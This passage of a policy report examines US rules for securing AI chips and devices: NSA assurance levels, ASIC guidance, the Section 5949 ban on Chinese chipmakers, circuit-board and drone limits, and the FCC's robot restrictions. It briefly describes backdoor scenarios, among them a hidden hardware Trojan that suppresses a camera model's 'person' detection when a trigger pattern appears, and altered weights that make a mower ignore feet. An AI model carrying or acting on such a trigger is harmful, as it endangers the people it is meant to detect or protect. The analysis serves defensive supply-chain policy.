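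An official could argue for a lower level because the army has other weapons, and the NSA says that a system belongs at LoA1 if alternatives can make up for its failure in real time. That argument works if the weapon merely stops, but it is much weaker if the weapon attacks the wrong people, since another weapon cannot undo the damage. An official could argue for LoA3 if the same chip were in so many weapons that one Trojan could disable them all at once and interrupt essential operations. The criteria refer to harm to the United States and do not mention foreign civilians, whose deaths would count only so far as they affected American interests.

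The chip is the same in both products, but at LoA2 the programme has to consider a cleared insider or a team that spends 50 person-years on the attack. Evidence that was good enough for the reconnaissance drone may not be enough for the weapon. A company that hopes to sell the chip for both would do well to collect the stronger evidence from the start, because it cannot observe the design work after it is finished.

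If the drone used a Jetson module instead, the levels would be less useful. In 2022 the NSA listed three planned or available guides for commercial off-the-shelf parts. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* includes reports on FPGAs, ASICs and third-party IP, but none on commercial parts.

### The 2026 guidance for ASICs

The NSA and the JFAC laboratories published two reports on ASICs on 25 August 2026. One is the catalogue of threats in 18 categories, and the other describes protections for LoA1. Reports for LoA2 and LoA3 are still to come, according to Intelligence Community News. A programme developing the weapon's ASIC would therefore have to ask JFAC for advice or adapt the FPGA guidance, which has covered all three levels since 2023.

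Rambus lists 17 points in the guidance where an adversary might interfere, starting well before the design reaches the foundry. They include the design requirements, office computer systems, design scripts, the foundry's process information, the final layout, wafer manufacturing, testing, packaging, delivery and user documentation. The guidance is closer to the 2023 panel's view of the risk than the Trusted Foundry programme was.

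At LoA1, a programme has to address each relevant threat but can usually choose how. The guidance covers the following areas:

- Contracts and planning: programmes decide early what assurance they need and put it into their purchasing arrangements.
- People: engineers get access to design files according to their roles.
- Tools and purchased circuits: programmes assess design software and third-party IP, and do the design work in a protected environment.
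- Records and tests: teams keep the design in a controlled repository, set conditions for accepting each file and plan how they will verify the result.

For the drone's ASIC, this could mean that an engineer who lays out the memory circuits cannot edit the circuits that produce the final scores. The repository would record who changed each file, and a second engineer would approve each change. These controls would make it harder for a lone insider to tamper with the design. They would do less against a vendor who hid a Trojan in a sealed circuit block before delivery, so the programme also needs to examine third-party IP.

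Under the guidance, programmes carry out extra validation unless accredited suppliers do all the design and manufacturing. A chip that GlobalFoundries makes under its accreditation would therefore still need extra validation if an unaccredited company had designed it. According to Coleman, more than 80% of the GPS programme's existing approach overlapped with a draft of the LoA1 guidance for custom chips.

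### Firmware, software and shared packages

The August reports cover intentional threats to an ASIC, mainly a single piece of silicon in its own package, but not the firmware and software that run on it. That scope is sensible for an ordinary control chip, whose behaviour is mostly fixed in its circuits. But in an AI accelerator, the circuits only multiply and add, and the weights determine whether the result is "tank" or "tractor".

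A programme could therefore follow the ASIC guidance for the chip and separate software rules for the model without ever examining the chip and model together. The HAMLOCK attack exploits this gap.

The FPGA guidance is broader than the ASIC guidance in some respects. Its LoA1 threats include attackers swapping the configuration file in the finished device, interfering with assembly or the loading of keys, or compromising the single-board computer that holds the FPGA. If a designer builds the model into an FPGA's configuration, the guidance covers the file that contains it, but the ASIC guidance would not cover the same model loaded onto an ASIC as software.

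Multi-chip modules and 3D-stacked chips are also outside the main scope of the ASIC reports, although parts of the advice may still apply. This is a large omission for advanced accelerators, many of which package a processor with the memory that supplies its weights. Rambus adds that a security-critical chip may sit beside a commercial accelerator designed for a much less hostile environment. Rambus has an interest in the problem because it sells security technology for such chips, but its point is sound, since separate evidence for each chip does not establish what one chip can do to another.

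### Whether the AI security rules fill the gap

Congress has twice passed provisions that could cover more of the device. Section 224 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which set the missed deadline, required security standards for the Pentagon's chips, including commercial ones. Anything the Pentagon bought from January 2023 was supposed to meet them. Seven months after that date, Coleman's panel found there was still no standard for microelectronics assurance.

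Section 1513 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys. The framework must cover tampering, theft, and supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data. It therefore includes the software and weights that the ASIC guidance excludes, as well as some hardware, through the reference to counterfeit parts. The act leaves the detailed standards to the Pentagon and does not itself require anyone to test a model on the chip that will run it.

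Until a rule requires that test, the office that manages each weapon or drone makes the decision. The 2023 panel doubted that these offices were ready to make it. No guidance gave them enough information to judge how a weakness in one chip would affect a whole system, and many did not know what the JFAC laboratories could do for them.

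## Which chips the US government refuses to buy

A ban on named suppliers is easier for a programme office to apply than a rule that requires weighing evidence about a chip, because the office only needs to know where the parts came from. Congress imposed such a ban in Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. It applies to every executive agency, civilian and military, from 23 December 2027.

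Section 5949, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, names three Chinese companies. SMIC is a foundry, CXMT makes working memory and YMTC makes storage chips. The section also covers their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add a company by publishing a finding that a foreign government of concern, such as China's or Russia's, owns, controls or is otherwise connected to it.

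Only Congress can remove the three companies originally named in Section 5949. In February 2026, an update to a separate Pentagon list dropped CXMT and YMTC, but the Pentagon withdrew the update within hours, according to DLA Piper's *FAR proposed rule would prohibit certain semiconductor products and services* (2026). Section 5949 would have applied to both even if the update had stood.

The FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes the government's common purchasing rules, had until December 2025 to issue detailed rules for the ban. It published a proposal in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, but does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The ban's start date is set by statute, so further delay would leave sellers less time to learn what they have to do before it takes effect.

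### What counts as containing a banned chip

A chip is covered if one of the companies designed, produced or provided it. This includes chips that SMIC makes for other companies, even if the designer is American. An agency may not buy any electronic product that contains a covered chip. The text sets no minimum number or value, so a single memory chip is enough to rule out a product.

The ban goes further for critical systems, which include weapons, intelligence systems and military command networks. For these systems, an agency also may not buy a product that uses another product containing a banned chip. The FAR Council gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. If the drone contains a banned chip, the agency cannot buy the ground station for a critical system, even if the station itself contains no banned chips.

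The proposed rule covers ordinary commercial goods, down to the smallest purchases, but has several exceptions. The table shows how it would treat some purchases made in early 2028.

| Purchase | Allowed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A server with a processor that an American company designed and SMIC made | No | SMIC produced the chip |
| A spare YMTC storage chip for a computer the agency bought in 2026 | Yes | Agencies may go on using and repairing equipment they already had |
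| A commercial laboratory instrument with CXMT memory and no alternative source | Yes, until 23 December 2028 | Commercial products without an alternative get an extra year |
| A hotel room whose television contains CXMT memory | Yes | Commercial services are exempt, apart from computing and telecommunications |
| A ground station with permitted chips, for a weapon system, controlling a drone with YMTC storage | No | The station uses a product that contains a banned chip |
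| The same ground station for surveying farmland | Yes | The survey is not a critical system |

An agency head can also grant a waiver for up to two years after finding that no compliant product is available when needed at a reasonable price, and that the waiver is unlikely to compromise critical national security interests. The Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy can each grant waivers they judge to be in those interests. Whoever grants a waiver has to justify it to Congress within 30 days.

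The FAR Council describes waivers as "a bridge to near-term compliance", but agencies can renew them, and the text does not limit how often. In a related area, a July 2026 executive order aimed to make waivers rarer, so that defence contractors would find it harder to buy critical minerals and other materials from prohibited foreign suppliers (Renshaw, 2026, *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules*).

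### What a seller has to find out

Under the proposed rule, a company bidding for a contract certifies that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and will not supply banned chips. The company first checks its own records and any information available from suppliers' websites or supply-chain databases. If these sources aren't enough, it must require its direct suppliers to make the same inquiry and certify the result, and they may have to ask their own suppliers.

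Nobody in this chain has to commission an outside audit or open a device. A company may rely in good faith on a supplier's certificate unless it has reason to doubt it. The FAR Council considered asking for proof, such as a hardware bill of materials (a list of a device's components and their suppliers), but decided against it for now because of the cost and because too few electronics companies use such lists.

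A bidder that finds a banned chip has to disclose it with the offer, along with what the chip does and whether an alternative exists. The agency then decides whether an exception applies, whether to seek a waiver or whether to choose another bidder. If the contractor finds or suspects a banned chip after the contract is signed, it has 72 hours to report it. The statute would have allowed up to 60 days and required such notices only for critical systems.

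A contractor that reports a banned chip in somebody else's product does not face civil liability for doing so. If it made or assembled the product itself, it has the same protection only if it also shows a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the chips. The statute makes contractors responsible for any corrective work, which they cannot charge to the government.

A company that designs chips with American technology and buys from SMIC would also have to tell its non-government customers when a product contains banned chips. This might help a maker of household cameras, for example. But buying only from CXMT or YMTC does not trigger the duty, so the camera maker could hear about a processor from SMIC and not about the memory beside it.

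### Two cameras under the same rule

Suppose a federal agency wants 200 smart cameras for its car parks in January 2028. The camera it prefers has an AI processor designed by Ambarella and made by Samsung, and neither company is on the list. The camera's memory chip is a genuine CXMT part that works as its data sheet describes.

The seller asks the camera's maker about the chips, and the maker asks the factory that assembled the circuit board. The factory's parts list names CXMT, so the seller has to disclose it. Because cameras with other memory are on the market, the agency can't get the extra year allowed for products without an alternative, and it probably can't get a waiver either. It has to buy something else, although it could have bought the same cameras in November 2027 and used them until they wore out.

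The agency could not buy the camera even if it photographed every cell of the memory chip and found a perfect match with CXMT's layout, because the rule applies regardless of evidence about the individual chip. The memory is still a reasonable concern, since it holds the model's weights while the camera runs.

A second hypothetical camera has memory from a permitted company and a processor designed by an American firm and made by a permitted foundry. The processor includes third-party IP from a small vendor, and an engineer there hid a Trojan in it. When a certain pattern appears in the picture, the Trojan lowers the model's score for "person", so the camera fails to report an intruder who wears the pattern.

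This camera complies with the rule. The foundry built the layout it received, and each supplier has taken the care the rule requires and can truthfully certify that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC had no part in the chip. The NSA's Levels of Assurance might lead a military programme to examine the third-party IP in a custom chip, but they do not bind a civilian agency that buys a commercial camera.

The ban in Section 5949 therefore depends on who made a part, not on whether anyone altered it. In the same section, Congress also told the Commerce Department to set up a traceability initiative by December 2024 and to develop a framework for federal buying decisions that would consider tampering and dishonest insiders as well as origin. A contractor can comply with the ban without knowing about the framework, because the ban doesn't depend on it.

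### Circuit boards and the missing standards

A separate ban covers printed circuit boards, which chips are soldered to. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon may not acquire certain boards from entities located in, or controlled by, China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Congress passed this ban in the defence act for fiscal year 2021 and revised it a year later.

The Pentagon took the first step towards a rule on 2 July 2026, six months before the ban starts, by publishing an advance notice asking industry for comments. The ban applies to boards that handle data and are commonly connected to a network, if they perform a critical function in a non-commercial product or belong to a "defense security system", such as a weapon or a command network. According to *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Pentagon intends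 to focus on where the board was fabricated. Because the statute also mentions control, there is some doubt about whether the ban would cover boards from a Chinese-controlled factory in, say, Thailand.

Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026), another law firm's account, explains that the revised ban covers almost all boards in commercial products unless the Pentagon exempts them by regulation. The exemption is supposed to rest on the overdue chip-security standards required by Section 224 of the 2020 defence act. In its July notice, the Pentagon was still asking companies how to meet part of that requirement.

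The Pentagon proposes adopting two existing industry standards. IPC-1791 certifies trusted electronics assemblers, and IPC-1782 governs records of the materials and machines used to make a board. Together they could make it harder to add an extra component to a board unnoticed, but these records reveal very little about the circuits inside the board's chips.

The notice is much stricter about waivers than the chip rule is about certificates. Anyone who wanted to use a board from a banned country would need all of the following:

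- a current certificate under ISO/IEC 20243, a standard for trustworthy technology suppliers
- manufacturing records detailed enough to identify the base materials and the machines
- an independent test by a trusted assembler in the United States or an approved allied country, or by a Pentagon laboratory, before the board goes into a system
- protection of the board's unclassified design data

If the assembler has financial ties to the contractor, a Pentagon laboratory would have to check the result. Contractors would also keep the inspection images and records for at least ten years or the life of the system, whichever is longer.

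The Pentagon proposes to examine hardware from suppliers it distrusts, but under Section 5949 the government accepts other suppliers' own assurances. An independent test could find a change to a board from any country, and an attacker who knows the policy would prefer to work through a permitted country.

The Pentagon estimates that certification under IPC-1791 takes 8 to 16 months, so an assembler that applied on the day of the notice could not expect a certificate before March 2027, two months after the ban begins.

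### Foreign parts in military drones

Drones have had limits on foreign parts for longer. Section 848 of the same 2020 defence act bars the Pentagon from buying or operating a drone made in China, and Congress later extended this to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban also covers a drone made elsewhere if it uses a flight controller, radio, data transmission device, camera, gimbal (the mount that steadies the camera), ground control system or operating software from one of these countries. The act allows exceptions for purposes such as testing and training against enemy drones.

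The list reflects what worried Congress in 2019, chiefly drones that send pictures and flight data to China. It does not name the processor that runs an image-recognition model. That processor's origin may matter if it is part of the camera or flight controller, but a separate AI board is harder to fit into any of the categories. Section 5949 will cover part of this gap from December 2027, when it will bar federal agencies from buying drones that contain an accelerator made by SMIC, wherever the chip is on the aircraft.

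Like the chip ban, Section 848 would not exclude a camera containing a Trojan if the camera was made in a permitted country. It would keep out a Chinese gimbal that nobody had tampered with, even though a gimbal has only motors and a small controller and may never process an image.

### Why ban a company instead of testing its chips

The best reason for a ban is that tests are limited. The FAR Council argues that an adversary has many chances to add a backdoor while a chip is in production, and that the risks are far harder to identify once the chip is inside a product. A buyer who can't find a Trojan by inspection can reasonably ask who had the opportunity and motive to add one. A government that controls a chipmaker can order its engineers to cooperate, which is easier than bribing someone at a foreign company or breaking into its network.

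This argument is stronger for memory from CXMT and YMTC than for chips that SMIC makes to another company's design. CXMT and YMTC design and manufacture their own memory, so excluding them removes both the designer and the factory. For the SMIC chips, the ban removes only the factory, which Rekhi and colleagues consider less dangerous than the designer. The proposal does not cite a case in which any of the three companies altered a chip, so the ban is a precaution, and its value depends on how one judges China's intentions.

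Dependence on Chinese memory is a concern even if the chips contain nothing malicious. An agency could lose its supply in a crisis and have to look for alternatives at the same time as everyone else. The ban makes agencies start looking before that happens. The FAR Council points to the chip shortage during the pandemic, when deliveries of servers and network equipment slowed though nobody intended harm.

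Bans are also simple to apply. A purchasing clerk can check a parts list against a list of names much faster than a laboratory can image a chip. The government expects about 45,900 companies a year to check the electronics they sell it. No laboratory could examine that many product ranges, and a clear rule at least treats all the companies alike.

American circuit-board makers have a further reason to support bans, because they would get the orders. Their trade association, the PCBAA, has urged the Pentagon to exclude Chinese boards without further delay or loosening, according to 虎嗅网's *美国国防采购要排除中国PCB，本土企业先吵起来了* (2026), a Chinese business report. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies that buy boards, wants the requirements to apply to the affected commercial products only 36 months after the final rule. ITI's members would bear the cost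 of finding new suppliers and tracing the boards.

### What suppliers can't see

The most serious practical objection is that sellers often don't know whose chips they are selling. When the FAR Council first asked for comments on the chip ban in 2024, it received 18 responses. Some respondents advised against the planned measures because a banned part can enter a product at almost any stage of manufacturing. Others asked the council not to go beyond what Congress had required, or to let individual contracting officers decide when the ban applied. The council kept the ban general but added the extra year for commercial products.

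The inquiry may be shallow, judging by the council's estimates. It allows 12 hours for each prime contractor, the company that holds the contract, and four hours for each supplier. A supplier that has to trace a circuit board with 100 electronic parts would have 2.4 minutes per part. Many parts will be easy to trace, because a large chipmaker can answer for thousands of products at once. Cheap parts that come through several distributors, like those in the Navy helicopter, will be difficult.

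A counterfeiter could put another company's name on CXMT memory. Every certificate signed further up the supply chain would then be wrong, even though the signers were honest. A stronger ban gives sellers more reason to relabel chips, because a chip labelled as CXMT will be worth less to anyone who supplies the government.

The good-faith rule has a similar weakness. A company that asks few questions is less likely to find a banned chip and have to redesign its product. The FAR Council thinks the consequences of breaking the rule will deter companies from doing this. Those consequences may deter false statements, but it is harder to punish a company for accepting a supplier's certificate that looked normal.

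### The cost of complying

The FAR Council estimates the total cost to companies and the government at $530 million in the first year and about $150 million in each later year, or $1.86 billion over ten years. Small companies would bear about $352 million of the first year's cost. A large part of the cost is the time spent learning the rule. The council expects all of the roughly 550,000 organisations registered to do business with the government to spend four hours on this, at a combined cost of $194 million, though most of them will find that they have no banned chips.

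If a company does find one, the council estimates an average cost of $50,000 to switch to another product and $325,000 to redesign a product. Using a different memory chip may require changes to the circuit board and its firmware, followed by new tests. The smart camera's maker would also have to repeat any test of the model and the device together, because the old results came from different hardware.

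These totals are probably too low. The council assumes that 5% of the companies making an inquiry, "primes and subcontractors", will have to disclose a banned chip, but its figure of 2,295 is 5% of the 45,900 prime contractors alone. The council also expects 229,500 suppliers to make inquiries, and 5% of the combined group would be 13,770. If each had to replace a product at the average cost, first-year replacement costs would rise from $115 million to about $690 million. The true figure would be lower, since a supplier and a prime contractor will often report the same chip, but the council admits it has little information about how many products are affected.

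Factory capacity may limit the replacement of circuit boards more than money does. The United States' share of world production has fallen from 30% to 4%, and fewer than 145 American makers remain, 虎嗅网 reports. Even TTM, the largest of them, needs about four years to take a new plant from investment to full output. The report takes a Chinese point of view and emphasizes the strengths of Chinese factories, but ITI's request for three more years suggests that American buyers see the same difficulty.

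The board ban will not put much pressure on China either. Analysts at Citi, cited in the same report, value the world market for aerospace and defence boards at about $1.4 billion and expect the ban to affect less than 1% of demand for Chinese boards. Military orders on that scale are also too small to support a large new American industry, which is the same reason the Pentagon cannot get its own version of an advanced processor. TTM is expanding its production for the US military but is still investing in its factories in China.

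## Which foreign-made devices US consumers can no longer buy new

Section 5949 limits only what the government buys, so a family will still be able to buy the smart camera with CXMT memory in 2028. The main restriction on consumer devices is the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and telecommunications. The list stops new models of certain equipment from going on sale, but people can keep the devices they already own.

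### How the list keeps a device off the market

Almost every electronic device emits some radio energy and needs FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell it in the United States. Normally a laboratory measures the emissions to check that the device won't interfere with other devices. Equipment on the Covered List can't get authorisation even if it passes that test, and every applicant has to certify that its product is not on the list.

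Under a 2019 law, the FCC can add equipment to its Covered List only if Congress, a national security agency or a group of agencies with suitable expertise finds that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk, as Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains. Once the FCC receives such a finding, it must list the equipment. A group convened by the White House sent its finding on robots on 27 July 2026, and the FCC listed them the next day. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the mechanism "brutally fast" and hard for courts to undo.

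Shops can still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners can keep using them. The July restrictions do not affect federal purchases, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026), though agencies have their own purchasing bans.

### From named companies to whole categories

The first entries on the FCC's Covered List, in March 2021, were for five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since December 2025 the FCC has added four product categories, whoever makes them. The table combines the FCC's list (2026) with details from Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) and Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

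| Category | Added | What counts as foreign | Main exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones and their critical components | 22 December 2025 | Production in a foreign country, which the entry did not define | Toy drones; until January 2028, products on a Pentagon-approved list or meeting the Buy American standard |
| Household routers | 23 March 2026 | Any major stage of production abroad, including design | None by type |
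| Power inverters with remote connections | 28 July 2026 | Failing the Buy American standard | Since August, inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit |
| Mobile ground robots | 28 July 2026 | Failing the Buy American standard | None by type, though the definition leaves out several kinds of machine |

Makers in all four categories can also apply for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular product or group of products. Either the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can grant one for drones, routers and inverters, but only the Pentagon can grant one for robots.

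The drone entry covers finished aircraft and separate parts such as cameras, motors and batteries. The robot entry does not cover separate parts, so a company may still import a foreign accelerator or motor and build it into a robot in the United States.

### Whether a robot vacuum cleaner counts

The FCC calls the robots "advanced robotic devices", a phrase that suggests humanoids and robot dogs. The definition is much wider. It includes any machine that moves over the ground at a distance from its operator, following commands or sensor data, if it also has:

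- a combined weight, with any docking station, of more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg)
- a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, for which Bluetooth or Wi-Fi is enough
- software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation

Most robot vacuums with a dock and a phone app meet these conditions. The first announcement was unclear, but the FCC then confirmed that the ban includes household robots that vacuum floors, mow lawns or clean pools, according to Deseret News (2026). The FCC probably included them deliberately, because the determination relies partly on a security flaw in household robots. Sidley also concludes that consumer devices were intended targets, although Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggested that the FCC might have included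 them by accident.

The definition excludes road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robot arms. It gives "AI or machine-learning model weights" as an example of controlling software, but ordinary firmware is enough. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) distinguishes early robot vacuums, which did not use AI, from newer ones that do. A new foreign vacuum of the older type, with simple rules for turning away from furniture, would probably still be banned if it had Wi-Fi. A wall-mounted security camera is outside the robot entry because it doesn't move, even if it runs a much larger model.

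### What makes a robot foreign

A robot is fully exempt from the ban if it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules for government purchasing. The maker must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign, and parts of unknown origin generally do too.

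Suppose a company assembles a robot vacuum in Texas from $200 worth of parts. American factories supply the motors, battery, casing and dock for $140, or 70%. The remaining $60 is spent on Chinese parts, including the camera and a $15 processor that runs the recognition model. This robot counts as domestic, so the Covered List does not stop its sale. A robot made in Germany counts as foreign, even if its maker can prove where every chip came from and has tested the model and processor together.

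Household robots may face an even weaker test. The Buy American rules generally waive the 65% requirement for commercial off-the-shelf goods, as Morgan Lewis and Tom's Hardware point out. If that waiver applies, a mass-market vacuum assembled in Texas entirely from Chinese parts could count as American. But K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the FCC's guidance requires more than 65% American content, without mentioning the waiver. The difference matters to a Chinese brand deciding whether to open an American assembly plant.

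### Banned parts inside other companies' devices

A ban on Huawei's equipment did not at first stop other companies from using Huawei's chips. The FCC began closing this gap in October 2025 with a rule on ready-made radio transmitters. In July 2026 it extended the rule to "logic-bearing components", which roughly means parts that process data, such as processors, rather than simple parts like resistors.

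The new rule took effect on 13 October 2026. *Covered List Roundup*, a bulletin from the law firm Wiley, reports that about a week later the FCC barred two products from the US market because they contained logic-bearing components from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The rule applies wherever the finished device comes from, so an American product with a HiSilicon processor can also be barred.

This rule is closer to hardware assurance than the category bans are because it covers the chips inside a device, but it still depends on who made them. It applies only to chips from companies named on the list, and only if the company could not itself have got authorisation for the finished product. The rule could therefore block certain surveillance cameras that contain a Hikvision processor, but not every device that contains one. CXMT was not on the Covered List when the FCC published it in July,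 so the rule would not have affected the family's camera.

Wiley notes that no central list shows all the entities whose parts trigger the ban. A camera maker that buys a board has to find out who made each processor on it and whether that company is a subsidiary or affiliate of a listed one. The rule applies to new applications, so it lets devices that were already authorised keep their HiSilicon parts.

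### What a Conditional Approval requires

A robot maker that wants an exemption has to apply to the Pentagon by 1 January 2028. Morgan Lewis describes what the application must contain:

- the company's owners, directors and senior executives, and any support or influence from a foreign government
- a detailed bill of materials, with the country of origin of every component, of the design and of the software
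- who owns the product's intellectual property and who is responsible for software updates
- where the company makes, assembles and tests the product, and which suppliers it could not replace
- a timed plan to start or expand manufacturing in the United States, with planned spending, hiring and floor space

The company also has to explain why it doesn't already make the product in the United States. A corporate officer certifies the answers, and the company reports to the Pentagon each quarter on its manufacturing plan.

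Applicants do not have to submit chip design files or run hardware tests, such as comparing a chip with a golden chip or checking the model's answers on the finished device, though the Pentagon may ask for further information. K&L Gates expects manufacturing commitments to carry more weight than a technical audit. Such commitments, which can include wages at a new US plant, are not evidence about the circuits in a robot's processor.

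The supply-chain information could still be useful. From the bill of materials, officials could see that a robot's processor came from a particular company, or that one Chinese firm controlled its updates, but they would not see a Trojan in the robot's circuits. The FAR Council decided against requiring a bill of materials from companies that sell to the government, so in this respect a maker of household mowers faces a stricter requirement than a federal contractor.

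The first approvals for robots came on 9 September 2026, six weeks after the ban, and covered four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had found no unacceptable risk in those products. Six weeks is long enough to examine a mower's software and network connections, but too short to photograph every cell of a large processor.

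In October the FCC granted a waiver for Intel's factory robots. It was the first waiver to allow hardware changes to an already authorised robot model. Unlike a Conditional Approval, it did not allow a new model onto the market.

### The reasons for banning foreign robots

The determination contains arguments about all three things a buyer wants from a device: integrity, secrecy and supply. The table sorts these arguments, using passages the FCC quotes and a summary by the law firm Cooley (2026).

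| Risk | Property | Does it depend on a trained model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone takes over the robot or manipulates its movements | Integrity | No, though changing the model is one way to do it |
| Someone manipulates the robot's data | Integrity | No, but a model may act on the false data before a person sees it |
| Insecure updates over the internet | Integrity | No, though an update can replace the model |
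| The robot's sensors collect data for spying | Secrecy | No, though models give makers a reason to fit cameras |
| Foreign suppliers cut off or degrade deliveries | Supply | No |

K&L Gates lists three incidents that the determination cites. Two are the Unitree flaws that security researchers published in 2025. The third is a vulnerability discovered in early 2026 that gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, and to their live video, sound and maps of people's homes. These incidents are good evidence that careless robot software endangers privacy and control, but none of them involved an altered chip.

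A robot without a trained model could have failed in the same ways. An intruder who controls the motors can drive a robot into somebody's legs whether it steers by a neural network or by fixed rules. A model gives the intruder a less obvious way to cause harm, because replacing a few weights might make a mower ignore feet but still avoid trees. An onboard model also makes spying more efficient, since it could search hours of video for papers on a desk and send out a single picture.

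AI matters more to the economic argument. According to Sidley, the determination opens with the administration's AI Action Plan, which treats robotics as essential to national security. The fear is that the United States could depend on other countries for the machines that bring AI into factories and homes, leaving it exposed to what the FCC calls "the whims of foreign entities". That concern is reasonable because few American companies make these products, but it would apply equally to robots with perfect chips and no security flaws.

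### Security or industrial policy

Supporters of the ban say they want it to protect both national security and American robot makers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it primarily a security measure but welcomes a "protected commercial market" in which American robot makers can compete. It argues that the government has acted before foreign robots become as hard to remove as foreign telecoms equipment. Replacing a few thousand robots would be much easier than replacing tens of millions. John Moolenaar, who had called the Unitree flaw intentional, told the FCC that the decision protects the country and strengthens its robotics industry.

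Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, an analysis for CSIS, describes the list's expansion from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology, and considers it as economic policy as well as national security. The expansion changed what evidence officials need to exclude a product. They needed a reason to distrust Huawei in particular to put it on the list, but could exclude a Swedish mower with only a reason to distrust foreign mowers in general, leaving it to Husqvarna to obtain an exemption.

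A category ban is harder to evade than a ban on listed companies. A banned company can sell through a new brand or license its design to another company, and officials then have to find the connection. Moving production to another foreign country doesn't get around a ban on all foreign robots. But there was a narrower option, like the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, which restricts certain software and hardware linked to China or Russia and gives carmakers several model years to adapt. The robot ban applies to every foreign country and took effect at once.

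The August change to the inverter entry is the clearest sign that industrial policy affects the security judgement. The Pentagon, quoted by the FCC (2026), determined that foreign-produced inverters eligible for the manufacturing tax credit do not pose the risks identified in July. It argued that the president and Congress had already decided to treat those inverters as domestic. Eligibility for the credit may reduce dependence on foreign factories, but it does not make an inverter's firmware harder to hack.

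Companies that would pay for the change object to its breadth. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, estimates that the 2026 Covered List actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts further proposed rules. The association's policy site, Project DISCO, attributes about $4.4 billion to restrictions based on where a product is made, and argues that equipment from close allies does not carry the same risk.

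CCIA's members have an interest in a high estimate. Even if their estimate is right, $5.3 billion comes to roughly $8 a year for each American household. A household replacing a robot vacuum may pay much more than that, while one that never buys any of these products may pay almost nothing.

Evidence from drones suggests that bans can reduce supply quickly. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, said in an April court filing that the FCC had revoked the authorisations of 14 existing products and that the listing had blocked 25 planned launches in 2026. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% from a year earlier, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited by Tom's Hardware. But the category ban did not cause all of the fall, because DJI and another Chinese company, Autel, also face a separate entry specific to them.

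US shops still sell foreign-made robot vacuums. Vacuum Wars reports that Roborock started selling its Saros 20 Flow in the United States after showing it at a Berlin trade fair in 2026, probably because the model already had its authorisation. The restrictions should have more effect as existing models age. Consumer Reports notes that the dominant makers, Roborock, Ecovacs and Dreame, are Chinese and that most of the supply chain is overseas. If few of these makers get approvals, Americans will increasingly choose between older foreign models and a small number of domestic ones.

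### Older robots and insecure American ones

Robots already in homes keep their flaws, and the July listing could have made those flaws harder to fix. Rules that took effect in December 2025 prohibit most changes to listed equipment, including software updates. The FCC waived this prohibition for robots on the day it listed them, and owners can receive security updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to the FCC's waiver notice (2026). A household that bought a robot in June 2026 could reasonably expect to still be using it after that date.

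These updates can fix security flaws. Vacuum Wars reports a federal warning about vulnerabilities in two Eufy robot vacuums, which their maker fixed in new firmware. The ban is meant to protect people from hackers, but without a waiver it would have prevented a listed robot's maker from sending a similar fix.

The waiver does not cover hardware. If a researcher found a serious flaw in an authorised robot's processor, the maker would need a Conditional Approval or, as *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains, a separate waiver before it could use a safer chip in later units. Until then, it could legally keep selling the robot with the flawed chip. The FCC has often granted hardware waivers for routers, so the restriction may only delay the fix.

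Some security advocates want the government to remove older models from sale too. In June 2026 the FCC moved to bar imports of older equipment from companies named on the list, according to *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank. FDD argues in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that thousands of authorised devices still leave a gap. The FCC has also proposed to stop imports and marketing of previously approved "military-grade" foreign drones, the law firm Pillsbury reports. No comparable ban covers robots that were already authorised.

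Another FCC proposal would cut the number of unauthorised listed devices that an organisation can import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Forty robots are enough for a laboratory that wants to take a new foreign model apart, but not for a company testing a warehouse fleet. Makris and Finisterre found Unitree's hidden service on robots they owned. Ordinary researchers may find such work harder with new models that American shops don't sell, and fewer people will tinker with them.

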